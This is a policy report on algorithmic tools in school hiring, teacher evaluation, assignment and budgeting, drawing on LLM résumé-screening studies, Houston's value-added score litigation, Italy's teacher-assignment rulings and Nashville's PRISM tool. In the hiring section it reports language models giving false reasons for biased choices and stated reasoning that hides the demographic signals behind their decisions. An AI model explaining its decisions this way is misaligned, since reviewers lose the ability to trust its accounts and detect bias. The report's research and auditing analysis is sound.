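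The ratio also depends on where the district puts the cut-off. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching posts in a large Texas district. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rate 801 applicants from 1 to 5 based on their résumés and interview transcripts. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When a 4 also counted, White applicants passed more often. When a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, but the same scores could have supported three different audit findings. A district should therefore ask for the ratio at the cut-off it uses.

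An auditor also cannot tell from a low ratio alone what caused it. The second group may have had fewer licensed teachers, or the tool may have penalised an irrelevant trait that the group's members share. A high ratio doesn't prove that the tool selects well, since a lottery would produce a ratio near 1.0 while ignoring every qualification. An audit that covers only race and sex, the categories in New York City's bias-audit law, can also miss discrimination by age or disability.

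Above all, the ratio gives no information about individuals. In the example, 298 people fell below the cut-off, and nobody will open their files unless the district arranges it. One sensible check is for a reviewer to assess 30 of these files, chosen at random and mixed with some that passed, without seeing the scores. At five minutes each, the 30 rejected files take two and a half hours. If three of those applicants deserved to advance, the best estimate is that about 30 of the 298 did. If none did, there could still be around 25 good applicants among the 298, because a sample of 30 can easily miss them. Checking extra files just below the cut-off would find more of the close calls, but the district should count these separately because they are not typical of the rejected files.

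Wrongly rejecting applicants is especially harmful when few people apply. Heubeck cites an August 2024 federal survey of 1,392 public schools, in which 62% named a shortage of candidates as a top challenge.

### Earlier screening tools and good teaching

Researchers have run three tests of whether a screening score predicts how well someone teaches, all with tools older than today's language models. One used a statistical model built for the purpose, and the other two used scores that people gave.

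*Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History into Predictors of Performance* (Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues, 2019) studied applicants to Minneapolis Public Schools. The researchers used machine learning to turn applicants' job histories and stated reasons for leaving past jobs into measures such as the relevance of their experience. According to the University of Minnesota, the data covered 16,071 external applicants between 2007 and 2013, with retention and effectiveness measures for 2,225 of them. Relevant experience and reasons for leaving predicted student evaluations, observation scores, value-added scores and turnover.

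Such studies are limited because a district can observe the teaching only of the applicants it hires. In *Screen Twice, Cut Once*, Goldhaber, Grout and Huntington-Klein (2017) partly corrected for this using data from Spokane, Washington, where staff scored applicants on two rubrics. Staff sometimes added up the points incorrectly, which moved applicants up or down for reasons unrelated to their ability. The correction relied on these errors and on differences in competition between postings. An increase of one standard deviation in the screening score was associated with an increase of about 0.06 standard deviations in maths achievement, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It was also associated with a fall of about three percentage points in teacher attrition. The scores did not predict absences.

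*Teacher Applicant Hiring and Teacher Performance* (Jacob, Rockoff and colleagues, 2018) followed more than 7,000 applicants in Washington, DC, through written assessments, interviews and sample lessons. College grades and screening scores strongly predicted teachers' later evaluations. Applicants who did well in the screening were put on a list of recommended candidates, which helped them get jobs. Among those on the list, however, better scores were only weakly associated with being hired.

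These results are a good argument for structured screening, including screening that relies less on a principal's instinct. They are much weaker evidence about chatbots that score résumés from 1 to 100, because the Minneapolis model was trained on outcomes for that district's own teachers and an off-the-shelf language model typically has had no such training.

### Picking the better-qualified applicant

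Most tests of language models use an easier standard than whether the model picks good teachers. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, took real job descriptions and had two language models write a résumé for each that met all the requirements. They then made variants by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. Since the two résumés in a pair were otherwise alike, the researchers knew in advance which was better. The model being tested could choose either résumé or decline to choose.

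The table gives the share of pairs in which some of the tested models chose the better résumé. The ranges show how that share varied depending on which of the two models had written the résumés.

| Model tested | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
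| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |

The choice of model matters, so reusing the same prompts in a different product calls for caution. Most errors were refusals to choose, which would be harmless if a person then compared the two files. But a ranked list has to place one applicant above another, and when many applicants are nearly equal, the cut-off will often fall between two people the model cannot reliably tell apart.

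Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of résumés with identical qualifications. The models should have declined to choose, but most still chose a candidate more than 10% of the time when the résumés carried demographic signals. Some gave a false reason, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same. A reviewer who read only that explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

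The paper describes no teaching jobs. Average accuracy fell by six percentage points on a broader set of occupations, and by nine on real résumés that people had posted online. Even the test with real résumés measured only whether a model detects a listed qualification. A model could do that perfectly and still rank a well-qualified teacher who cannot control a class above other applicants.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used actual hiring results to compare general-purpose language models with Match Score, a product of their employer, Eightfold. Using roughly 10,000 pairs of real candidates and jobs, they measured how often each model scored a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The rate was 74% to 77% for the language models and 85% for Match Score. The lowest impact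 ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81 across the language models and was 0.96 for Match Score.

Eightfold has an obvious interest in that result. The test counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or an offer, so a model scored better by agreeing with recruiters, whatever their biases. If those recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when choosing candidates, the comparison would favour it further. The paper is better evidence that specialised and general models can differ widely than that a district should buy Match Score.

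Comparing applicants side by side can introduce another error. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two candidates with opposite strengths, then added a third who was slightly worse than one of them in every respect. Adding the third candidate made the models more likely to choose the better candidate it resembled. An old copy of someone's résumé left in the system could have the same effect. Human recruiters also make this mistake, and both models are now old. A district can avoid the problem by having the software score each application separately against the rubric.

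### Names, colleges and hobbies

Audits for racial bias usually change only the name on an application. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

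Those prompts were short, and a realistic prompt can change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found little bias in a simple test. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap in three leading models, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10%. The stated reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which one model reversed its decision when the demographic signal changed, so a principal could read every explanation and still miss the bias.

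These findings are consistent with the low impact ratios in Eightfold's data, because a name test holds everything else constant, while real groups of applicants differ in their work histories and schooling. A model may slightly favour Black names and still pass a smaller share of Black applicants overall. In Eightfold's data, GPT-4o passed 66% of Black candidates and 77% of Asian candidates, even though the researchers had masked the names. A district needs both tests, because the name test can isolate the model's response to race and the impact ratio measures outcomes for actual applicants.

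Redaction may not fully prevent the first problem, because a résumé without a name still contains clues about the applicant's identity. Sparks gives the example of an algorithm that could identify an older woman of colour from her colleges, professional memberships, career gaps and graduation dates. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni affiliation to anonymised résumés, using two historically Black institutions and two predominantly White ones of similar standing, and found that several models favoured candidates from the Black institutions. They could remove most of the bias by editing how a model represents race internally, but a district that rents a commercial model cannot do this because it has no access to the model's inner workings.

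A résumé can reveal an applicant's ethnicity and gender even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés with no names but with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore. The models they tested could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from languages, and gender from activities and hobbies. Résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gaps.

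Deleting the languages field would not be enough to hide an applicant's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept languages identical across 620 résumés and varied only the description of community work and interests. The models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, and their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint.

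In that test, however, revealing an applicant's background barely affected the score. The average difference between minority and Anglo-Australian applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100. When Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two résumés and banned ties, the selection ratio was 0.39, low enough to suggest discrimination, but the disparity disappeared once they allowed ties. The models had mostly been picking whichever résumé came first. An auditor who forces a choice can therefore report discrimination that is not there, so a district reading an audit should check whether the auditor allowed ties and also tested each pair of résumés in reverse order.

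The two studies differ less than their headlines suggest. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, but their shortlisting test counted only the résumés with the top score for each job, so a one-point difference could decide the outcome. Real shortlists can work the same way. A tiny average gap would matter if many applicants were at the cut-off, though neither experiment shows how often that happens.

For teachers, the closest evidence comes from the Texas applications. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, the impact ratios changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. The language models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may score applicants differently, but the applications will contain much the same clues to race and gender.

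Redaction is still worth doing because it protects privacy and stops a principal from favouring his old college. But it should not replace testing the results, and it hides useful information, since colleges and dates also show whether someone studied the right subject and how long they have taught. A clerk could replace the colleges and dates with the facts the job requires, such as "chemistry degree" and "meets the experience requirement", before the file reaches the software or the principal.

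### The alternative is also biased

People screening applicants without AI are a poor benchmark for fairness. In a field experiment in Boston and Chicago, which Gao and colleagues took as a model, applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding names. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Most of the newer language models had gaps of about that size or smaller, and these usually favored applicants with Black-sounding names. A district that rejects a tool because it is biased should check whether its principals are less biased than the tool.

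The strongest evidence that automation can improve hiring comes from research on interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated everyone and decided whom to hire. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

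The AI interviews produced more relevant information, which recruiters then used to make their decisions. This allows better oversight than a score with a cut-off, because the recruiter had a full interview to judge. The results may not transfer to schools, because a month in a call centre is a weak guide to a career in teaching, and teachers may like the process less. Sparks reports that Teach Away, an international teacher-recruitment firm, surveyed job-seekers on its platform, and 30% said they had withdrawn from an application because the process felt too impersonal.

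The University of Washington experiment suggests that a district cannot rely on a committee to correct a biased tool. Using software and people together helps when each supplies information the other lacks, as in the interview experiment.

### The rejection rule at iTutorGroup

In August 2023, the EEOC announced a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, a group of companies that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the agency, the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The companies denied the allegations.

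This was a fixed rule, and anyone who read it could have seen that it was unlawful. Recruiters could not have found it by reviewing the applications that passed, because nothing in those files was wrong. An impact ratio by race could also have looked normal. An applicant exposed the rule by applying twice with the same details but different dates of birth and receiving an interview only as the younger person. Age discrimination is also among the claims in *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending class action over a vendor's screening software.

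A district can run the applicant's test itself. It can detect a fixed age limit with one pair of applications whose ages fall on either side of the limit. A language model's bias may change only a few decisions in a hundred, so detecting it takes thousands of pairs. Five thousand pairs should be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in GPT-3.5. Scoring them would cost roughly $105 at the price Anzenberg and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, about $10.50 per thousand résumés. Indianapolis and Golf could do this with the tools they built. A district that rents its screening software would first need the vendor's permission.

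## Evaluating, dismissing and assigning school staff

A school district owes more to its teachers than to job applicants. When a Texas district proposes to dismiss a teacher, she can hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses before a hearing examiner and address the board before it votes. In principle, this is much stronger human review than a principal's glance at a ranked list of applicants. But a hearing corrects errors only if someone there can check the evidence, and nobody in Houston could check the scores used to evaluate teachers.

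### Houston's value-added scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District judged its teachers partly by value-added scores, based on their students' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a product called EVAAS. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014–15, and ratings of classroom practice and professional conduct made up the rest. Some subjects and grades had too little standardised testing to produce a score.

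The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued in 2014, and a detailed description of the method appears in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). Leaving out some complications, SAS compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance:

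index = (growth of the teacher's students − state average) / standard error

The result, called the Teacher Gain Index, put each teacher into one of five ratings.

| Index | Rating | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above | Students substantially exceeded average growth |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above | Students exceeded average growth |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference | Students met expected growth |
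| −2 to just under −1 | Below | Students fell short of average growth |
| Under −2 | Well below | Students fell substantially short |

The labels describe how much students learned, but the index also depends on how certain the estimate is. Suppose one teacher's students grow 1.2 points less than average, with a standard error of 0.5. Her index is −2.4, so she is "well below". Another teacher's students grow 3 points less than average, with a standard error of 2. His index is −1.5, so he is only "below", although his students fell further behind. The district can be more confident that the first teacher differs from the average, but a principal reading the ratings would think her students did worse.

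### Either side of a cut-off

A teacher with an index of −1.99 was rated "below", and one with −2.01 was rated "well below". Rothstein, an expert witness for the teachers, told the court that there was no meaningful difference between them. The arithmetic supports him, because the index is measured in standard errors and the two scores differ by only a fiftieth of one. A slightly different group of students, or a few children having a bad morning on test day, could easily have moved either teacher across the line.

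Chance also misplaces teachers who are further from the cut-off. If the errors follow a bell curve, a teacher whose index would be −1.5 without luck would still score below −2 about 31% of the time. Of every 1,000 teachers whose effect on students was exactly average, about 23 would score below −2. These figures assume that the standard error captures all the uncertainty. That assumption favors the system, since the teachers also argued that scores changed with the choice of test and statistical model.

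Averaging three years of scores reduces the random error by about 42% if the errors in different years are independent. But some teachers would still score just above or just below −2, a problem with any rating system that turns a continuous measure into categories. This matters little when the label decides who gets an extra classroom visit, but in Houston the label could contribute to a dismissal.

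### Why hearings did not solve the problem

A hearing can correct a wrong score only if someone finds the mistake. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them from the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it neither verified or audited the scores nor paid anyone else to. It did give each teacher a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to her, and the share of their instruction for which she was responsible. A teacher could notice a child on the list she had never taught, but she could not find an error in the test data or the code.

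A teacher also could not recalculate her own score. The district conceded that any attempt would fail, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with far more access to the code than a teacher would have had.

Correcting a known mistake was also difficult. The district told teachers in a document that it could not recalculate one person's score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. The judge inferred that one score could be accurate only if all of them were, so a teacher would need the data behind everyone's scores to verify her own. Even a hearing examiner who found an error would not have known the correct score.

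The examiner could in theory have ignored the score, which the district described as only one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. The judge replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer would or could freely disregard a score that the district itself used to identify ineffective teachers. He cited two district policies from 2012. One made insufficient growth in value-added data a reason not to renew a contract. The other set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective, whom the board's monitoring system defined as those with value-added scores of −2 or lower. The district also evaluated its principals on whether it met that goal.

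The district never came close to its goal. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of the teachers rated ineffective left, so at least three quarters kept their jobs each year despite their scores. This is probably the best evidence for the district's position, but it does not show that principals had examined the scores and found them wrong. A principal may keep a teacher because dismissal takes months or because nobody else has applied.

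Many of the teachers who left never had a hearing. The union's president identified 12 members with continuing contracts whom the district had targeted over low scores between 2012 and 2014. All of them resigned, retired or moved to another post without termination proceedings. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers whom it had proposed to dismiss or not renew because of their performance and their students' lack of progress. Taking severance may well be sensible for a teacher who cannot show that her score is wrong, but then no examiner considers the score.

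The other parts of the appraisal may not have been independent of the score either. A supervisor's rating of classroom practice can expose a bad score only if it is based on what the supervisor saw, but the teachers alleged that the district made supervisors bring these ratings into line with value-added scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found a genuine dispute about the facts. If the teachers were right, the score influenced up to 80% of the 2014–15 appraisal instead of 30%.

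### What the court decided

On 4 May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith denied the district's motion for summary judgment on the teachers' procedural due process claim and granted it on all their other claims. Summary judgment ends a claim without a trial when the important facts are not in genuine dispute. The procedural claim could therefore go to trial, but the judge did not find the district liable or forbid it to use the scores.

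In their procedural claim, the teachers argued that they had no meaningful way to challenge a dismissal based on a score they couldn't check. The claim relied on the property interest their contracts gave them in their jobs, which the Fourteenth Amendment protects. The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers in a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*. The controllers had lost their jobs because laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine samples, but the samples had been destroyed and could not be retested. The appeals court held that it was not enough to explain the laboratory's methods and let the controllers question its director.

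The judge observed that a Houston teacher was in some ways worse off than an employee challenging a drug test, because drug testing is a settled technique and measuring a teacher's effectiveness is not. He did not think SAS should have to publish its trade secrets. If a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

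The teachers lost on whether the scores were rational, whether the system was too vague to tell them how to improve, and whether aligning supervisors' ratings with the scores denied them equal protection. On rationality, the judge drew on three decisions from other courts:

- In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld Florida's use of test data to evaluate teachers whose own subjects or students the test did not cover. It reasoned that a method could be poor and still be rational.
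- In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), a Tennessee court upheld the use of school-wide scores for teachers of untested subjects. As an example of a truly irrational measure, it suggested judging a Tennessee teacher by the test scores of students in Arizona.
- In *Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), another Tennessee court rejected a challenge from teachers who had missed out on bonuses. It reasoned that a 68% confidence level must be acceptable, since a civil trial can turn on a probability of 51%.

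The comparison in *Trout* is loose, because a civil court weighs all the evidence about a disputed fact, while a confidence level describes how a statistical procedure performs over repeated samples. The Houston judge still agreed with the general conclusion that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. These cases conflict with his decision less than their outcomes suggest, because the courts considered whether a government could reasonably use such scores at all, while he let the case go forward on the separate question of whether an individual teacher could check her own score.

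That question never reached trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported that the district agreed in October 2017 to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The wording of the agreement seems to allow scores that teachers can verify. No court determined how many of the old scores were wrong.

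### The case for value-added measures

Value-added scores have advantages over a principal's opinion. They measure student growth, so a teacher does not lose points just because her students started the year behind. They are calculated the same way in every school, and a principal's friendships cannot affect them directly. The district told the court that 42 states and the District of Columbia used some measure of student performance in teacher evaluations, though such measures include more than value-added scores.

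Rothstein, the teachers' own expert, agreed that there was pretty good evidence that a teacher's EVAAS score correlated with the teacher's effect on growth in standardised test results. In *Trout*, nobody disputed that researchers had validated Tennessee's version, also an SAS product, for this purpose. The two sides did dispute this in Houston, where the teachers argued that the scores were volatile, inconsistent with other measures of good teaching, and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. Loewus reported that these included classes of English learners and classes of high-achieving students.

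A score can be informative about teachers in general but too uncertain to justify dismissing one of them. Suppose teachers' true effects vary about as much as the random error in their scores. The correlation between score and true effect would then be about 0.71, which is high for a measure of job performance, but a teacher with an index of −2 would still have about an 8% chance of being better than average. Scores with this much error are accurate enough to compare training programmes across hundreds of teachers, or to choose whose lessons to observe. I think an 8% risk of dismissing a better-than-average teacher is too high without other evidence.

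### Italy's assignment software

Italy used software to decide where teachers would work. A 2015 law known as *La Buona Scuola* ("The Good School") authorised a national hiring plan, and in 2016 the education ministry ran a national transfer round. Both relied on algorithms that the teachers could not examine. In 2019, two rulings by Italy's highest administrative court set out the state's obligations to the teachers.

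In the hiring plan, each teacher listed all the country's provinces in order of preference. Those qualified to support pupils with disabilities also said whether they preferred support posts or ordinary ones. The law required the procedure to go through a teacher's provinces in order and look in each one for the type of post she preferred. Unlike Houston's score, the procedure applied a fixed rule to facts that people could verify, such as a teacher's place in the ranking.

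The results still seemed to break the rule. The teachers in the first case had asked to work in upper secondary schools. The ministry offered them lower secondary posts, in subjects they had never taught and provinces far from home. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the plan, teachers ranked below them got posts in their home province and chosen subject. This may be partly because the later phase added posts after the higher-ranked teachers had already received their assignments.

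The 2016 round was larger. *Italy* (Chiusi, 2020) reports that the software sorted 210,000 transfer requests and, citing the newspaper *La Repubblica*, that its mistakes affected 10,000 teachers. That would be about 5% of the requests. The software sent some teachers from Puglia, in the south, to Milan instead of placing them in their own region. It also moved two teachers with autistic children from Calabria to Prato, in Tuscany.

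### The rulings of 2019

The Consiglio di Stato's April 2019 decision, *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), concerned the 2015 hiring plan. The judges wanted to encourage automation for standardised procedures with verifiable data and no room for discretion, partly because it rules out an official's negligence or malice. But they held that the algorithm is itself an administrative rule, so the state must make it knowable. People must be able to learn who wrote it, how it reaches a decision, what it prioritises and which data it uses, in language that a citizen and a judge can understand. A judge must also be able to review the data, the process and the logic of the rule.

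The judges invalidated the procedure because nobody could explain why higher-ranked teachers had received worse posts than lower-ranked ones, and they did not require the teachers to find the fault in the code. By then the ministry had reassigned the teachers, after a 2017 interim order required it to look again for suitable posts "beyond" the automated process.

The December decision, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), concerned the 2016 transfers. The ministry argued that its algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its own instructions. The court replied that the ministry had to prove this, and drew three principles from European law:

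- People have a right to know that an automated decision concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic.
- The process must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the automated decision.
- The authority must correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects.

The court also held that companies that supply software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it, so an Italian authority cannot use a vendor's trade secrets to justify an unexplained assignment. Under the Houston judge's ruling, however, a Texas district could keep them secret if it stopped using the score for dismissals.

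*The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment Relationships* (Marongiu, 2023) describes a 2017 ruling by the Lazio regional court that a plain-language memorandum was not a substitute for the source code. A teacher without programming skills needs the memorandum as well as the code. To check her own assignment, she would also need the vacancies and rankings that the software used.

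The human check is the hardest of the three principles to apply. Spending five minutes on each of 210,000 transfers would take 17,500 hours, and an official looking at one teacher's file might not know that a lower-ranked colleague had received the post that teacher wanted. *Italy* (Galetta and D'Ancona, 2026) interprets the case law as requiring the authority to verify the algorithm in advance and keep testing and updating it. This is more practical than checking every transfer and more likely to find a faulty rule, but it does not give a wrongly assigned teacher someone to complain to.

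In *Case 3* (Zußner, 2026), which collects national answers to a hypothetical case very like Italy's, D'Ancona adds that an Italian teacher could have the decision annulled if no law authorised full automation and the authority could not show that an official had contributed. The Dutch contributors write that their law does not generally require a human check before an automated decision, but a human must fully reconsider the decision if the person affected objects. Reviewers can therefore spend their time on contested cases, but this approach protects only people who realise that something is wrong.

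Another problem in the December case came from the ministry's rules. They kept support teachers in the same type of post for five years, which shut them out of the transfers, while the ministry waived a comparable restriction for other teachers. The court agreed that this was unequal treatment. A human check of the outputs would not have solved this problem, because software could have applied the rules perfectly and still produced the same injustice.

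### Substitute teachers since 2020

In 2020, the ministry introduced another system for teachers on temporary contracts, who made up about one in five of Italy's 907,929 teachers in the 2020/21 school year. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy's school system* explains that the system replaced meetings that candidates had to attend in person. The software compares teachers' scores and preferences with the vacancies and makes a provisional match. If it then finds a suitable candidate with a higher score, it gives the post to that candidate instead.

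A serious flaw in the system was that each new round started where the last had stopped. Suppose a teacher ranked 40th lists ten schools, none of which has a vacancy in the first round, and the software works down to number 100. The next round starts at number 101, so if one of her schools then has a vacancy, the post goes to someone with a lower score and she remains unemployed. According to AlgorithmWatch, the system classed people like her as "drop-outs".

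This apparent programming error was also in the written rule. Obiettivo scuola's *GPS 2026, c'è il ripescaggio* (2026) quotes a 2024 ministerial order that gave later vacancies to candidates ranked after the last person the procedure had considered. An official who checked an assignment against the order would have found nothing wrong. The flaw becomes obvious only when someone asks what happens to the candidates already passed over. A test with a few invented candidates would have raised that question before any real teacher lost a post.

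The teachers then had to find out which court could hear their cases. A union, Gilda degli Insegnanti, asked to examine the software and went to the Lazio court after it did not receive all the material it needed for a technical analysis. In a separate case in May 2023, that court held that the ministry assigns substitutes as an employer, so disputes over these assignments belong in the ordinary labour courts. Marongiu regards this as a departure from the 2019 approach, but he sees a way to reconcile the two by distinguishing challenges to the algorithm as a whole from challenges only to its effect on a teacher's own rights.

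In February 2026, the ministry changed the rule so that, from the 2026/27 school year, each round reconsiders candidates who have not yet received a post. In May, *Supplenze scolastiche 2026/2027* (Razzano, 2026) described years of litigation over the old rule and reported that the unions were still wary of how the ministry would apply the new one.

*Caos supplenze, bollettini corretti dopo le nomine* (2026) reports complaints from Simone Craparo, a Gilda official, that local offices published September's appointments and then corrected or cancelled them hours or days later. In Agrigento, the office republished its list at ten in the evening. Craparo said that one teacher was already on the ship to the island of Lampedusa when the appointment was withdrawn.

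The article attributes such corrections to administrative or data errors, such as a vacancy an office entered wrongly, and not necessarily to the algorithm. As in Houston, fixing one error can affect other people, because running the round again may change later appointments. Houston did not recalculate promptly, whereas the Italian offices do recalculate, and teachers who have already rented a flat bear the cost. Craparo proposes finishing the assignments about ten days before the end of August, so that offices can correct mistakes before anyone travels.

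By mid-September, *Bollettini GPS* (2026) was reporting mistakes in posts reserved for protected groups and in the priority given to people who care for disabled relatives. Some teachers with permanent jobs also remained in the substitute rankings, because it was up to them to have their names removed. Staff were correcting the lists by hand, which delayed later rounds. The new rule removes one known cause of wrong assignments, but these accounts rely largely on complaints and include no error counts, so they cannot show whether it has reduced the total number.

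Teachers also still struggle to check the results. When someone with fewer points gets a post, the published list does not always show whether they had a reserved place or a legal priority. If the list gave the reason beside each name, perhaps as a code to protect private details about health and family, more teachers could check a result without formally requesting documents.

A law passed in September 2025 restates the court's principle for AI in public administration. Galetta and D'Ancona explain that it limits AI to a supporting role and makes a person solely responsible for the decision. The law uses the European Union's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A program that only applies fixed rules to a ranking may fall outside that definition, in which case teachers would still have to rely on the court's principles.

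### Nashville's job titles

Metro Nashville's school system in Tennessee used AI in 2026 for a staffing problem that was easier to review. The district, which has 12,000 employees, had created jobs for decades without consistent titles, according to *Why This Large District Used AI to Simplify Its Org Chart* (Peetz Stephens, 2026). The district found 435 people called "specialist" in 24 pay grades, often with different job descriptions.

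The district worked with Vanderbilt University's Data Science Institute to build PRISM, a tool that examined 992 titles covering more than 1,000 non-teaching jobs. Wayne Birch, who works on compensation for the district, calls PRISM's five model roles "team members". Each role analyses a job's title and description to decide whether it needs a new classification. The developers instructed the roles to disagree where necessary instead of endorsing one another's work. PRISM flagged higher-paid administrative posts for human review, and Birch's team reviewed all of the tool's work. Senior leaders will decide what happens next.

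This arrangement gives the reviewer more information than a Houston hearing examiner had. She can read the title, the description and the proposed change, and she doesn't need access to secret code to disagree. Correcting one job is also unlikely to alter hundreds of others.

Birch said that when a job's description did not match its title, PRISM reclassified the job correctly about 80% of the time, roughly what he would expect from a person. Peetz Stephens does not report how many cases the figure is based on or who decided which answers were correct. If the judges had already seen PRISM's suggestions, automation bias could have raised the figure. It also does not measure how often PRISM missed misleading titles or flagged accurate ones.

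The attentive reviewer described earlier, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of correct outputs, would reduce a 20% error rate to 12%. The district has not published how many of PRISM's proposals Birch's team changed, or how often those changes were right, so outsiders cannot tell how close the team came to that reduction.

There is also no published test of whether the disagreement between the models helped. If five independent reviewers were each right 80% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. PRISM was right about 80% of the time with all five roles working together. Either the individual roles were less than 80% accurate or they tended to make the same mistakes, which would not be surprising if they used the same underlying model. This comparison is rough because the roles may not vote. The district could test the design by running one model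 alone on the same titles and comparing the results.

Job descriptions can also be wrong. Birch gave the example of a director who does no management work and may therefore be overpaid. If that director's description is ten years old, she may have gained a staff of six since then. Neither PRISM nor a reviewer who reads the same description would detect the change. The director and her supervisor would know about it, so the district should show them the description and the proposed classification before changing her pay.

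## Setting budgets and allocating money

Pay and benefits make up most of a school district's spending, so the budget largely determines who has a job and which students get extra help. Software can forecast how much money a district will have and help divide it among schools. People can later check the forecast against the actual amount, but they can't fully check the division against later figures because it also reflects priorities.

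### From enrolment forecast to board vote

Most state funding follows enrolment, so the finance office starts by estimating how many students will attend next autumn. A common method, called cohort survival, moves each class up a grade and adjusts for the share of students who usually return. If a district has 800 third graders and 97% usually return for fourth grade, it expects 776 fourth graders. Kindergarten needs a separate estimate, often based on births five years earlier. A machine-learning model can add information such as new housing or charter school openings, but it also produces an enrolment estimate.

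The office then uses the enrolment forecast to estimate revenue and staffing. At 25 students per teacher, 776 fourth graders need 31 teachers. Each school receives a share of the posts or dollars, sometimes with more for students who have greater needs. If planned spending exceeds expected revenue, the superintendent proposes cuts. The board holds hearings and adopts a budget, and a few months later the autumn count shows how accurate the forecast was.

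| Stage | Where a model can enter | What people can check later | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment forecast | Predicts students by grade and school | The autumn count | How cautious a figure to use |
| Staffing | Converts students into posts | Actual class sizes | The target class size |
| School allocations | Scores or ranks students' needs | Whether the score predicted the outcome | Which needs attract money, and how much |
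| Proposed cuts | Estimates savings and drafts options | Whether the savings appeared | Which services to lose |
| Board adoption | Summarises the budget or public comments | Whether the summary matches the originals | How to vote |

Small errors in enrollment forecasts can be expensive because costs fall more slowly than revenue when fewer students arrive than expected. Suppose a district budgets for 10,000 students at $10,000 each, but only 9,800 arrive, so it loses $2 million. If the 200 missing students had all been in the same eight classrooms, the district could manage with eight fewer teachers. But if they are spread across 400 classes, there is only one empty seat for every two classes, and the district can close almost none of them.

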